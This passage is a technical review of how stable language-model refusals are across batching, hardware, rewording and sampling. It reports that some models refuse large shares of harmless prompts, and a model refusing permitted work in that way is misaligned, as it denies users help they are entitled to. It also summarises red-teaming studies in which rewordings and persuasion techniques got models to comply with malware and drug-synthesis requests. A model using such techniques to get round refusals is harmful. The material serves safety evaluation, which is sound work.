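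The corrected rate is almost the same as the control's 0.14%, so the first study is no longer good evidence that safety answers are more fragile than others. The control rate is uncorrected, but the control questions are multiple-choice, so a program can mark them fairly reliably.

The true rate could also be higher than 0.16%. The reviewer looked only at rows where the scorer had recorded a change, and the scorer can miss real flips. For example, it may count a response as a refusal if the model opens with a refusal phrase and then gives the harmful content.

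To check that the timing of separate requests did not cause the flips, Kadadekar also sent the prompts to the server as one list. Safety labels changed in 0.80% of rows, and the two methods agreed on 99.4%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because flips are so rare that the methods would agree on about 98.7% of rows even if no prompt flipped under both.

### Fifteen models

The second study extended the test to 15 models. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026) gives the results for the two groups that make up the total:

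| Models | Safety labels changed | Capability labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| First 7 | 0.63% | 0.47% |
| Further 8 | 0.85% | 1.09% |
| All 15 | 0.75% | 0.80% |

Together, the two groups show no general tendency in either direction. The first seemed to confirm that safety suffers more, but the second gave the opposite result.

The differences between models were larger, ranging from no safety flips for TinyLlama 1.1B to 2.39% for Phi-2. Some rates may be low because the model rarely refuses. SmolLM2 1.7B, for instance, gave only 25 refusals at batch size 1. The method used to train a model to refuse did not predict its flip rate, although 15 models are too few to rule out a modest effect.

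The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was the share of its answers whose wording changed at all (a correlation of 0.91). Some correlation is inevitable, since a label can only change if the text does. The measure is still useful because a tester can compare texts without a judge. The lab suggests that a model whose wording changes in more than 15% of answers probably has a safety flip rate above 1%. Nobody has yet tested this rule on other models.

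The scorer also recorded more flips in the safer direction, with 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. In the first study, unsafe changes were more common. All of these labels were automatic, and scoring errors can favour one direction. The five apostrophe errors, for example, all looked like changes from refusal to compliance. If false flips were as common here as in the first study, most of the 240 would be false, so the two-to-one ratio is only weak evidence that real flips favoured refusal.

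### Whether the other requests matter

Servers usually add new requests to a batch as earlier ones finish, so prompts from different users run side by side. This raises the question of whether one user could weaken a model's refusals to other users by flooding the server with harmful prompts. Kadadekar's third study gave three small models 468 safety prompts, each processed alone and alongside four sets of seven other requests.

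In Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026), refusal rates differed by at most 1.06 percentage points, and jailbreak prompts in the batch had no more effect than harmless ones. This fits the explanation above, in which rounding depends on the size of the batch but not on the content of the other requests.

However, the study could easily have missed a small effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 4.7 points, or about 22 of the 468 prompts, and would have missed a change of 3 points more often than not. It also confirmed that requests shared a batch in only 22.1% of the cases it checked. If all the others ran alone, an average change of 4.7 points would require a change of about 21 points among the requests that shared a batch.

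Few answers flipped, and 28 of the 31 flips across three of the sets were towards compliance. With a mixture of harmless and jailbreak prompts in the batch, 11 answers changed from refusal to compliance and one changed the other way, which lowered the refusal rate by 0.7 points. If both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 0.6% of the time.

This is some evidence, though not strong, that sharing a batch at all made these models slightly less likely to refuse, whatever the other requests were. All three sets reused the same prompts and solo answers, so one unusual solo answer could count as three flips. The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because Kadadekar's paper describes a model as the judge in this study, while the lab's report states that only the automatic scorer was used.

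### Replacing the kernels

In the fourth study, Kadadekar tested the cause by rerunning 55 rows whose automatic labels had changed in the first study. He used vLLM, a popular program for serving models, on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Between the solo and batched runs, 22 labels and 25 texts changed with the standard kernels, and none changed with batch-invariant kernels.

If the kernels made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur less than once in a million tries. Scoring errors cannot explain it, because the texts themselves stopped changing. The study is therefore good evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the changes on this set-up.

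It does not show how common such flips are, because Kadadekar chose rows that had flipped before. Few of the flips involved refusals. In Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026), 10 of the 22 flips were on bias questions, 8 on misconception questions and only 4 on jailbreak-style prompts. The automatic scorer again assigned the labels, so some of the 22 may not be real changes in behaviour.

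The other 33 rows had flipped on the laptop GPU used in the first study but did not flip on the H100, even with the standard kernels. The models and prompts were the same, so a list of unstable prompts from one machine can be a poor guide to another.

Batch-invariant kernels also do not make a model safer. With them, 19 of the 55 rows got the lowest possible score both alone and in a batch.

### What a test at temperature 0 covers

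When the hardware, software and batch are fixed, a prompt's compliance probability at temperature 0 is either 0 or 1. In a live product the load varies, so the probability is the share of the time that the model would comply. A tester who sends a prompt to a quiet server a hundred times may get identical refusals and learn nothing about how the model answers when the server is busy.

Testing one large batch can miss changes that occur in smaller ones. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a prompt to Qwen3 8B got a different answer in a batch of 8 but not in batches of 32 or 128. Text length also matters. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on their model's score gaps at 512 tokens. At 384 tokens, it changed about 54% of the gaps in batches of 8 and 16, and none in batches of 32. A tester who used only 512 tokens would wrongly conclude that the model was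 fully repeatable.

Kadadekar recommends testing refusals with the batch setting and kernels that the product uses, and including control questions. Compression should be tested first, since it changes refusals far more than batching does. This advice is sensible, but the rates behind it should not be applied to today's largest models. The first, third and fourth studies used the same three small models, and the 15-model totals leave out the project's three larger models, which had 7 to 15 billion parameters. All four studies also used temperature 0. At higher temperatures, random sampling would probably cause many more flips than rounding does.

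The alternative is to remove the variation by using batch-invariant kernels in both the test and the product. vLLM's *batch invariance* documentation lists the models its developers have tested in this mode, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for another serving program. The main drawback is speed. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard kernels and 42 seconds with the faster of two batch-invariant versions. Gond, Kamath and colleagues object in *LLM-42* that this slows every request, including those that don't need a repeatable answer.

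Batch-invariant kernels remove only the effect of load, so a different GPU or software version can still change the rounding. Yuan and colleagues varied the batch size, GPU type and number of GPUs across 12 set-ups. At temperature 0, one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across those set-ups. The variation disappeared in 32-bit arithmetic. An operator who moves a tested model to new hardware therefore needs to test its refusals again, even if the kernels are batch-invariant.

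## The same request in different words

Two users who want the same thing rarely type the same words, and a model may refuse one and help the other. Each wording has its own compliance probability, so the responses can differ because the wording changed or because the model sometimes responds differently to the same wording.

Repeated answers can separate these causes. Suppose a request has several wordings, wording w has compliance probability p_w, and p̄ is the average over all of them. If a tester draws two wordings independently and takes one answer to each, the labels differ with probability

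2p̄(1−p̄)

If the tester draws one wording and takes two answers to it, the labels differ with probability

2p̄(1−p̄) − 2Var(p_w)

where Var(p_w) is the variance of the compliance probability between wordings. The gap between the two, 2Var(p_w), is the part that comes from wording. If a model always answers one wording and answers a second one 20% of the time, the two probabilities are 48% and 16%, so wording accounts for two-thirds of the flips. A tester who takes only one answer per wording cannot do this calculation, and some of the best-known results on rewording come from tests of that kind.

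### Rewordings of refused requests

Heverin wrote requests for ransomware notes, malware code and similar material, kept the ones the model refused, and sent 25 rewordings of each. An escape is a reworded request that gets partial or full compliance.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 65 | 66 |
| Answers to rewordings | 1,625 | 1,649 |
| Partial compliance | 0.98% | 1.70% |
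| Full compliance | 3.38% | 3.58% |
| Any escape | 4.37% | 5.28% |
| Original prompts with at least one escape | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| The same share if escapes were evenly spread | 67% | 74% |

The last row shows the result if every rewording had a 4.37% chance of an escape. The share of GPT-4o's prompts with at least one escape would then be 1 − (1 − 0.0437)²⁵, or 67%. The actual share was about 30%, and those prompts averaged about four escapes in 25 rewordings. Escapes were therefore concentrated in a minority of prompts, as Larsen and others found with unchanged prompts.

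Heverin's data don't fully support the conclusion that tests with a single prompt overestimate how safe a model is. The original prompts had a refusal rate of 100% only because Heverin discarded the ones that the model answered, so almost any second test would have given a lower rate. Testing one wording per request and keeping all the results would avoid this bias in the average. It would still miss most of the prompts that the model only occasionally answers, which is the better reason to try several wordings.

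It is also unclear how many of the escapes came from the rewording, because Heverin reports neither the temperature nor any repeats of the unchanged prompts. Suppose the model would answer a prompt 16% of the time in its original wording, which is about the escape rate among the affected prompts. That prompt would have an 84% chance of being refused at the first check and entering the study. If it were then sent another 25 times unchanged, the chance of at least one escape would be about 99%. A minority of such prompts could produce much the same table even if the wording had no effect.

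Wording probably had some effect, because escape rates differed across the five families of rewording that Heverin used. If wording had no effect, differences that large would arise by chance about 0.9% of the time for GPT-4o and 0.1% of the time for GPT-4.1. Heverin calls the effect small because Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.08 and 0.09 for the two models. But V cannot get near 1 when escapes are this rare. Even if the families were equal in size and all of GPT-4o's escapes had come from one of them, V would have been only about 0.30.

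The type of material requested made a larger difference. GPT-4o complied at least partly with 16.0% of the rewordings that asked for ransomware text, 6.7% of those that asked for keylogger code (a keylogger records what someone types) and none of those that asked for malware code. For GPT-4.1 the rates were 24.0%, 9.3% and zero. The ordering is plausible because a threatening note is ordinary prose, which is harder to tell apart from fiction or training material than working malware is. The exact rates are less trustworthy because they may be based on very few original prompts. For example, a single prompt with 25 rewordings would produce the ransomware rates if GPT-4o complied at least partly with four of them and GPT-4.1 with six. Heverin adjusted the statistics for the similarity between rewordings of the same prompt, but that adjustment is unreliable when a category has only a few prompts.

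### Refusal Boundary Entropy

Heverin summarises the mixture of labels around a prompt with Refusal Boundary Entropy (RBE). If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the shares of refusal, partial compliance and full compliance among the answers to its rewordings, then

RBE = −(q₁ log₂ q₁ + q₂ log₂ q₂ + q₃ log₂ q₃)

with a share of zero adding nothing. The result is in bits. It is 0 when all 25 answers have the same label and reaches its maximum of log₂ 3, or 1.585, when the three labels are equally common. A prompt with 21 refusals and four full compliances has an RBE of 0.63.

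Entropy reacts strongly to a rare label. One full compliance in 25 answers gives 0.24 bits, about a quarter of the 1-bit maximum for two labels. The flip probability 2p(1−p) for the same prompt is 7.7%, about 15% of its own maximum. A tester who cares about occasional failures might therefore prefer entropy, although a single refusal mislabelled as full compliance would raise it by the same amount.

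The two headline values are 0.293 for GPT-4o and 0.346 for GPT-4.1. Heverin calculated them by pooling all of each model's answers, which removes the information about how often a model changes its response to the same request. A model that always refuses 96 requests out of 100 and always answers the other four has a pooled entropy of 0.24 bits and never flips. A model that answers every request 4% of the time has the same pooled entropy, but it does flip. The pooled value adds no information to the three overall rates in the table above.

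Entropy calculated separately for each prompt is more useful. Its median was zero for both models because most prompts had no escapes, and GPT-4.1 had the higher mean and maximum. Heverin takes this and GPT-4o's lower number of partial answers as a sign that GPT-4o refuses more tightly. The evidence for a real difference is weak, because a gap between 4.4% and 5.3% could easily be chance in samples of this size, even before accounting for how the escapes cluster on a few prompts.

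### Rewordings that change the request

A flip counts against a model only if both wordings should get the same answer. Heverin describes the rewordings as changing how a request is phrased but not what it asks for. That is doubtful for at least two of the five families of rewordings. One adds a limit, such as asking for a high-level description that nobody could use, and another moves the request from a procedure towards a concept. A third changes how much detail the user wants. A model that refuses to write a working attack tool and then explains in general terms what such tools do has arguably behaved well both times.

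The coding makes it hard to tell how many escapes were real failures. Full compliance means the model supplied the requested material or enough detail to create it. More than two-thirds of the escapes in both models got that label, which suggests many were real failures. But if a reworded prompt asked only for a general description, a general description might count as the requested material. A breakdown of full compliance by family, with the milder families left out, would give a better estimate of how often wording alone turns a refusal into compliance.

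*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) shows that whether a model refuses can depend heavily on what the user asks for. Jordan sent prompts from ten public test sets to six commercial models. Some prompts that were not plainly harmful were sometimes refused and sometimes answered by the same model. Many of these asked for something the user could act on, such as instructions or a script. Jordan rewrote 265 of them as requests for an explanation of the same topic and sent each new version four times. For 263 of the 265, none of the four answers counted as a refusal. If the rewriting had made no difference, about 29 would have had no refusals.

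The result does not depend much on the two judges, since counting their disagreements against the model only lowers 263 to 257. The result is therefore good evidence that a small edit can move a prompt from the middle of the refusal boundary to well inside the answered side, provided the edit changes what the user will receive. It is little evidence about edits that only swap synonyms or change sentence order. Jordan notes that the study lacks the matching control, a paraphrase that still asks for the original instructions or script.

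Any test of rewording needs that control. Without it, a model that explains a subject but sensibly refuses to supply a tool would look unstable, while a model that refused everything connected with the subject would look reliable.

### Harmless requests and over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request, often because it shares words with harmful ones. Testers measure it with prompts that only look dangerous. A flip on such a prompt is easier to interpret than one on a harmful prompt, because the model should always comply.

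The rate depends heavily on the list. The table shows the share of prompts that each model refused in Jordan's test. Each model answered each prompt once, and an answer counted as a refusal only when both judges agreed.

| Model | XSTest (250 prompts) | OR-Bench-Hard (1,319) | FalseReject (1,187) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
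| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

XSTest, an older handwritten list, no longer distinguishes these models. On the newer lists, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused a third to nearly half of the prompts. Some of these prompts may deserve a refusal, since the labels "harmless" and "harmful" are judgements, but the models clearly still differ in which prompts they refuse.

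These numbers exclude requests that never reached the model. For Claude Opus 5, a separate filter run by the provider blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, almost three times as many as the model refused. Over all 7,664 prompts in the study, the filter blocked 794 and the model refused 790. A user would experience both as refusals, but a tester measuring the model's consistency has to count them separately, because the filter may react to rewording differently than the model does.

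Averages like these can hide large differences between wordings. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) reports how often a model refused to recommend a local business or professional. Averaged over several wordings, the model refused 31% of the questions about doctors, 40% of those about nursing homes and none about restaurants. But it never refused when asked for a list. With two other wordings, which asked for advice or mentioned trust, it refused 64% to 84% of the time for doctors and nursing homes. Depending on the wording, a tester who used only one could have found no over-refusal or a model that was nearly useless for recommending doctors and nursing homes.

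The effect of wording also depends on the task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) tested several older open-weight models on rating how offensive a text was. They refused most often when the prompt let them answer however they liked, with rates from 40% for Gemma 2 9B to 74% for Llama 2 13B. On a task that asked whether one sentence follows from another, wording made little or no difference to refusals. This would be expected if wording matters mainly for requests already near the refusal boundary.

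Rewording a prompt can change the size of an effect without changing its direction. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more requests from criminal cases when the prompt began with a claim of legal authority. The study checked this by rewording two of these openings. Apertus, an open-weight model, refused 34 of 200 requests (17%) with the original lawyer opening and 57 (28.5%) with the reworded one. A Llama model refused 11 and 12 with the corresponding pair. All these counts were far above those without any opening, so the finding that claims of legal authority increase refusals still holds, but the refusal rate for Apertus depends on an arbitrary choice of wording.

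### An attempt to measure consistency across paraphrases

In *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built ParaGuard, a set of harmless prompts, to study whether rewording a request changes a model's refusals. They took 2,000 prompts from existing over-refusal tests and generated five paraphrases of each. After filtering, they ran each model on 10,724 prompts at temperature 0.

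They argue that a refusal rate cannot show whether a model refuses consistently, and the arithmetic supports this. Qwen 3 8B refused 500 of the prompts, or 4.7%. If all 500 came from different groups of paraphrases, a quarter of the 2,000 groups would contain both a refusal and an answer. If the refusals instead filled about 90 groups completely, no group would contain both, but the refusal rate would be the same.

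The obvious measure is the share of groups with mixed answers. Anonto and colleagues instead look up, for each refused prompt, the five most similar prompts that the model answered, and these can come from anywhere in the set. They score each pair as

0.4 × drift + 0.1 × shift + 0.5 × contrast

Drift is the average distance between the numerical representations of matching tokens in the two prompts. Shift is the difference in the probabilities that the model assigns to those tokens, and contrast is the difference in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text. The prompt's Confusion Index is the average over the five pairs. The Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts with an index of at least 0.75, and Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the index.

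| Model | Refusal rate | Confusion Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.9% |
| o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |

Anonto and colleagues report that Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused equally often but had very different Confusion Rates. They conclude that Qwen's refusals are much more consistent than Mistral's.

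That conclusion doesn't follow from the index, because all three parts of the score rise as the two prompts become less alike. If a model refused one prompt and answered another that differed by only a comma, the contradiction would be as clear as possible, but the score would be close to zero. A refused prompt whose nearest answered neighbours are only distantly related would score high, although there may be a good reason to treat them differently. Models that refuse a lot, such as the two Llamas, also have fewer answered prompts, so the nearest ones will tend to be further away. The score also uses each model's own representations and probabilities, which may not be on the same scale across models.

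The cut-off of 0.75 magnifies small differences between models. The nine models' average indices range from 0.670 to 0.754, while their Confusion Rates range from 0.4% to 50.1%.

Some of the inconsistency may also be a reasonable response to a change in meaning. A paraphrase could stay in the set if a standard program gave it a similarity of at least 0.60 to the original, on a scale where identical sentences score 1. Sentences on the same topic can reach 0.60 while asking for different things. The prompts are also not plainly harmless, because the safety filter kept prompts with middling risk scores, from 0.30 to 0.70.

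The labels came from keyword matching, and Jordan's data give an idea of the error this could introduce. A search for typical refusal openings put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, the search found 7.0% and the judges 11.5%. Because the error can go in either direction, a correction that works for one model would make another's figure worse.

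Anonto and colleagues report that Mistral 7B's refusals were most often confused for low-risk paraphrases, at around 60%, and more coherent for risky-looking ones, where 28% were confused. The shares and group sizes imply 19 confused refusals out of 32 in the main low-risk group and 5 out of 18 in the high-risk group. In a second low-risk group the rate was 27%, or 3 of 11, no higher than for the risky prompts. The pattern would matter for developers if it held up, but the sample is too small to support it.

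ParaGuard could still answer its question by counting the groups with mixed answers, which would be simple because the prompts are grouped and labeled. Running the unchanged prompts a few more times would show how many of those groups would have been mixed even without the rewording.

### Separating wording from chance

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, come closer to isolating the effect of wording. They took harmless prompts that a model refused, replaced one word in each with a synonym, and collected ten answers to each version. An independent judge found that the synonyms kept the meaning. Eight open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters answered the same texts, and the replacement lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model.

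As a control, they replaced a different word that they expected to have no influence. This changed the refusal rate by at most 2 points, which could be chance in every model, so sampling and the mere act of editing a prompt cannot explain a fall of 28 points. The labels were also reliable by the standards of this field, with a kappa of at least 0.96 both when the same judge repeated the labeling and when another judge did it.

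An ordinary paraphrase probably has a smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues picked the word using a procedure that looks for the one that most influences the refusal, while a user who rewords a question doesn't know which words matter. But most paraphrases change more than one word. When the researchers removed a whole phrase, which also alters the request, refusals fell by 4 to 50 points.

A benchmark's refusal rate thus depends partly on its writer's vocabulary. The same model could score quite differently on two lists of equally harmless questions. Zhang and colleagues recommend that safety tests control for vocabulary, which seems right, although this is easier when comparing two versions of a prompt than for a whole list.

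Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) used a far larger sample in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* to test whether well-known principles of human persuasion also work on models. They tested three commercial models on six requests about making regulated drugs. For each of seven principles, they used two prompts, one that applied the principle and a control that didn't. They ran 500 conversations for each of the 252 combinations, 126,000 in total. Compliance averaged 35.3% with the control prompts and 51.3% with the persuasive ones.

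With 500 conversations and a rate near 35%, the margin of error is about 4 points, so one pair of prompts is enough to detect a difference of 16 points. Heverin's 25 rewordings, with one answer each, could not reveal such a difference for any single wording. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of a model and a principle, and 19 of the rises were larger than chance would readily explain.

All seven sets of control prompts made the same six requests of the same three models, and none was meant to persuade. Their compliance rates were 19%, 23%, 24%, 25%, 47%, 54% and 57%. That 38-point range is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. Each rate comes from about 9,000 conversations, so sampling error is negligible. The controls were not designed to be compared with each other, and they differ in context and format as well as wording, so the range does not isolate the effect of paraphrase.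 But it shows that a single "baseline" compliance rate for a request means little without the exact prompt.

Newer models often hedge, so Meincke and colleagues labelled each answer as no, partial or full compliance. A language model assigned the labels, and its ratings correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. The labels are accurate enough for comparing averages over thousands of conversations, since errors that affect both kinds of prompt equally will largely cancel. They would be too noisy for deciding whether a particular conversation had flipped.

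Earlier messages in a conversation can change how a model answers the same prompt. Jordan wrote 60 questions that asked for a critical opinion about real institutions, such as which airline has the worst safety culture. Nine models each answered every question ten times on its own and ten times after a harmless factual question on the same topic. The earlier question lowered compliance in all nine, by an average of 17.8 points. It had no such effect on prompts from the public test sets, so the effect may be specific to opinion questions. A test that sends every prompt in a new conversation will not detect whether earlier messages raise or lower compliance.

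### How rare borderline prompts are

Several of these results depend on how many prompts have a compliance probability well away from 0 and 1. If few do, the model's behaviour is mostly predictable and testers can concentrate on the exceptions. A tester who looks for these prompts by counting requests with a refusal rate between 40% and 60% may find almost none simply because of how the test is designed. If the model answers each of three wordings once, the refusal rate can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so no request can fall in that range, whatever the model's compliance probabilities are.

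The table shows what would happen to a request that a model refuses exactly half the time.

| Answers per request | Chance that the measured rate is 40% to 60% | Chance that all the answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 6.3% |
| 10 | 65.6% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 73.7% | under 0.01% |

With three answers per request, a quarter of these perfectly balanced requests would look completely stable and the rest would seem to lean one way. Even with twenty answers, about a quarter would fall outside the band. An empty band is therefore informative only if the test collected enough answers per request for balanced requests to fall inside it.

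Jordan's data offer a better estimate because they include repeats of the unchanged prompt. Jordan sent every prompt once to each of the six models, then sent the refused prompts four more times, except the plainly harmful ones. Depending on the model, between 1.9% and 15.0% of the refused prompts got mixed answers. Across all six models, that was about 400 of some 4,500 pairs of a model and a refused prompt.

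These shares limit how common borderline prompts can be. Jordan required at least three answers on which both judges agreed. With three answers, a prompt with p between 0.2 and 0.8 gives a mixed result at least 48% of the time. Borderline prompts can therefore make up at most about 31% of refusals for the least steady model and 4% for the steadiest. The true shares are probably much lower, because prompts with a much lower p also sometimes give mixed results. When Jordan sent the mixed prompts once more, the models complied with 23.1% of them, compared with 42.3% in the answers used to select them, so many were evidently closer to a steady refusal than they had seemed from four answers.

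The design excludes some borderline prompts in other ways. A prompt with p = 0.5 had an even chance of being refused in the first round, and if the model answered it, Jordan never tested it again. Prompts on which the judges often disagreed could not count as mixed either, and many of these probably got hedged answers. GPT-5.6 Sol had only nine mixed prompts, but some of this apparent consistency may come from its default settings, which produce unusually little random variation. In Jordan's main experiment, 23.3% of the pairs of answers it gave under identical conditions were exactly the same, compared with less than 0.7% for the models from Anthropic and Google.

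Larsen's test was very different but found a similar share, with 6.7% to 12.0% of harmful prompts unstable by the 0.8 criterion. Heverin's 28% to 32% is higher, but it counts any prompt with at least one escape in 25 rewordings, which can happen even when p is far below 0.2. Together, the studies suggest that roughly one in ten prompts or fewer on public test sets are borderline.

Like a flip rate, though, this proportion depends on the choice of prompts. Many public prompts are either blatantly harmful or obviously innocent, and models have little trouble with those. People who look for borderline prompts can find them. Jordan's most productive methods for writing opinion questions yielded 40 questions, and Opus 5 refused 28 of them at least once in four tries. Meincke and colleagues ran a pilot to find requests that models sometimes refused and sometimes answered, and found one in each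 of the six drug categories they used.

An average compliance rate near 50% is not enough to identify such prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with Jordan's 60 questions 58.8% of the time overall, but it answered 26 of them every time and complied about 27% of the time on the other 34.

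## Where the threshold is placed and how many answers flip

The number of borderline prompts depends on which prompts are chosen and on where the line between refusal and compliance falls. A short calculation shows how both affect the number of flips, and why two testers can report very different flip rates for the same model.

### A formula for the average flip probability

Suppose each prompt has a tendency to be answered, m, which is high for a cake recipe and low for bomb instructions. Each run adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ, and the model complies if the sum exceeds a threshold t. If the noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), the compliance probability is

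p = Φ((m − t)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. A prompt exactly at the threshold has p = 0.5, and one that lies 2σ below it has p = 0.023.

Two answers to the same prompt get different labels when the threshold lies between their two sums. On average, two independent draws of the noise are 2σ/√π apart, or about 1.13σ. Let f(m) be the density of prompts, meaning the share of prompts per unit of m. If the density varies slowly near the threshold, the chance that the threshold falls inside the gap is the density there times the average length of the gap. The average flip probability is therefore about

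(2/√π) · σ · f(t)

Integration gives the same result. The average of 2p(1−p) over all prompts is ∫ 2p(1−p) f(m) dm. If we substitute u = (m−t)/σ and treat the density as constant, this becomes 2σ f(t) ∫ Φ(u)(1−Φ(u)) du. The remaining integral equals 1/√π.

With noise of σ = 0.5, about 2.8% of answer pairs disagree when the density of prompts at the threshold is 0.05, and about 17% disagree when it is 0.30. The difference comes entirely from how many prompts lie near the threshold.

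The same argument works for more than two answers. A prompt counts as flipped when the threshold lies between the lowest and highest of its n sums, and the average distance between those two sums grows with n.

| Answers per prompt | Average spread of the noise | Flipped at density 0.05 | Flipped at density 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13σ | 2.8% | 17% |
| 5 | 2.33σ | 5.8% | 35% |
| 20 | 3.73σ | 9.3% | 56% |

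The approximation is worst where the density changes quickly. If the tendencies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the density is 0.30 at about 0.75 from the centre and 0.05 at about 2.04. The exact shares of disagreeing pairs at these points are 16.2% and 3.7%, so the formula is close at the first point but about a quarter too low at the second.

The threshold can represent the refusal boundary or a judge's scoring cut-off. If it is a judge's cut-off, m is the typical score of the model's answers to a prompt, and the judge adds its own noise. The variances of independent noise sources add, so a judge as noisy as the model would raise both σ and the number of flips by about 41%.

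Temperature is one source of σ. When a model chooses between a refusing token and a complying token, the usual sampling rule is equivalent to adding noise from a logistic distribution, whose width is proportional to the temperature T. If m is the gap between the two scores, the average flip probability is 2T·f(t), so halving the temperature should halve the flips. (In terms of σ, the constant is 1.10 instead of 1.13, so the exact shape of the noise hardly matters.)

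Real flip rates rise more slowly than this. In the October 2026 version of Larsen's study, flip rates over five seeds average 7.8% at temperature 0, 13.9% at 0.3, 16.8% at 0.7 and 19.4% at 1.0 across the four models. Between 0.3 and 1.0 the temperature more than triples, but the flip rate rises by only about 40%. This is partly because server and judge noise are present at every temperature. The density may also be far from constant, with many prompts very close to the threshold and fewer a little further away.

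### Sparse and crowded regions

The number of flips depends on how many prompts lie close to the threshold as well as on the noise, so a model with large noise can flip less often than one with small noise. The number of flips can't be used to judge whether the threshold is in a good place, because a model that always complies and a model that always refuses both have none.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B refused 89.5% of harmful prompts in English but 4.4% of the same prompts in Amharic. If the average refusal rate is r, the average flip probability is at most 2r(1−r), because variation between prompts can only lower it. If these rates also held for repeated answers, the limit would be 18.8% in English and 8.4% in Amharic. The model could therefore look more consistent in Amharic even though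 it refuses far fewer harmful prompts there.

The topic of a prompt also affects how close it is to the threshold. Larsen sorted his prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable by the 0.8 criterion, compared with 22% of the 118 hacking requests and none of the 15 self-harm requests. (The October 2026 version lists two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, as the source of the prompts, not BeaverTails.) The exact percentages are doubtful because, together with the 20% he reports for 30 misinformation requests, they imply 132 unstable prompts, but his highest overall figure for any model is 14.3% of 876, or 125. Overlapping categories might explain this. An error of that size would still leave a large difference between copyright and self-harm requests.

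Noise can also change the average compliance rate, even though it pushes prompts in both directions equally often. In the bell-curve example with the threshold 2.04 from the centre, the model complies with 2.1% of prompts without noise, 3.4% with σ = 0.5 and 7.5% with σ = 1. Far more prompts lie below the threshold than above it, so more cross upwards than downwards. For a model that refuses most harmful requests, extra noise therefore tends to produce more harmful answers as well as more flips.

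### Where partial compliance is counted

Larsen's three labels allow two scoring cut-offs. A conservative rule counts partial compliance (hedged answers) as compliance, while a lenient rule counts it as refusal. He applied both rules to the same answers from all four models.

| Scoring rule | Flip rate over 20 runs | Mean SSI | Prompts with SSI below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labels | 24.9% | 0.946 | 10.2% |
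| Partial counts as compliance | 17.8% | 0.968 | 5.3% |
| Partial counts as refusal | 11.4% | 0.976 | 4.8% |

The three flip rates also give the share of prompts that received both a refusal and a full compliance. A prompt flips under the conservative rule if it has at least one refusal and at least one other label, and under the lenient rule if it has at least one full compliance and at least one other label. Only prompts with both a refusal and a full compliance flip under both rules, and every prompt that flips when all three labels are kept separate flips under at least one of them. The share with both is therefore 17.8% + 11.4% − 24.9%, or 4.3%.

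Larsen reports that about a quarter of prompts flipped, but only about one prompt in 23 was fully refused in one run and fully answered in another. Another 13.5% varied between refusal and partial compliance, and 7.1% between partial and full compliance. Flips involving partial compliance can still matter, since a partial answer may contain harmful material, but they are less alarming than the headline figure suggests.

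If the noise is similar at both cut-offs, the ratio of the two flip rates equals the ratio of the densities. The density between refusals and hedged answers would then be about 1.6 times the density between hedged and full answers.

The noise-and-threshold formula fits one of the two binary results well. A mean SSI of 0.976 over twenty runs implies a flip rate of 11.7% and an unstable share of 4.7%, assuming normal noise and a constant density. Larsen found 11.4% and 4.8%. For the conservative rule, the same calculation gives 15.6% and 6.2%, while the actual figures were 17.8% and 5.3%. Under that rule, more prompts had one or two labels that differed from the rest, and fewer had an even split, than normal noise would produce. Occasional judge errors could cause this, because they can affect prompts far from the threshold.

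A tester could lower the flip rate by more than a third by switching from the conservative to the lenient rule. The model would be no more consistent, and every hedged answer would count as safe, including those that gave the user something harmful. The cut-off should depend on which answers could cause harm, not on how low it makes the flip rate.

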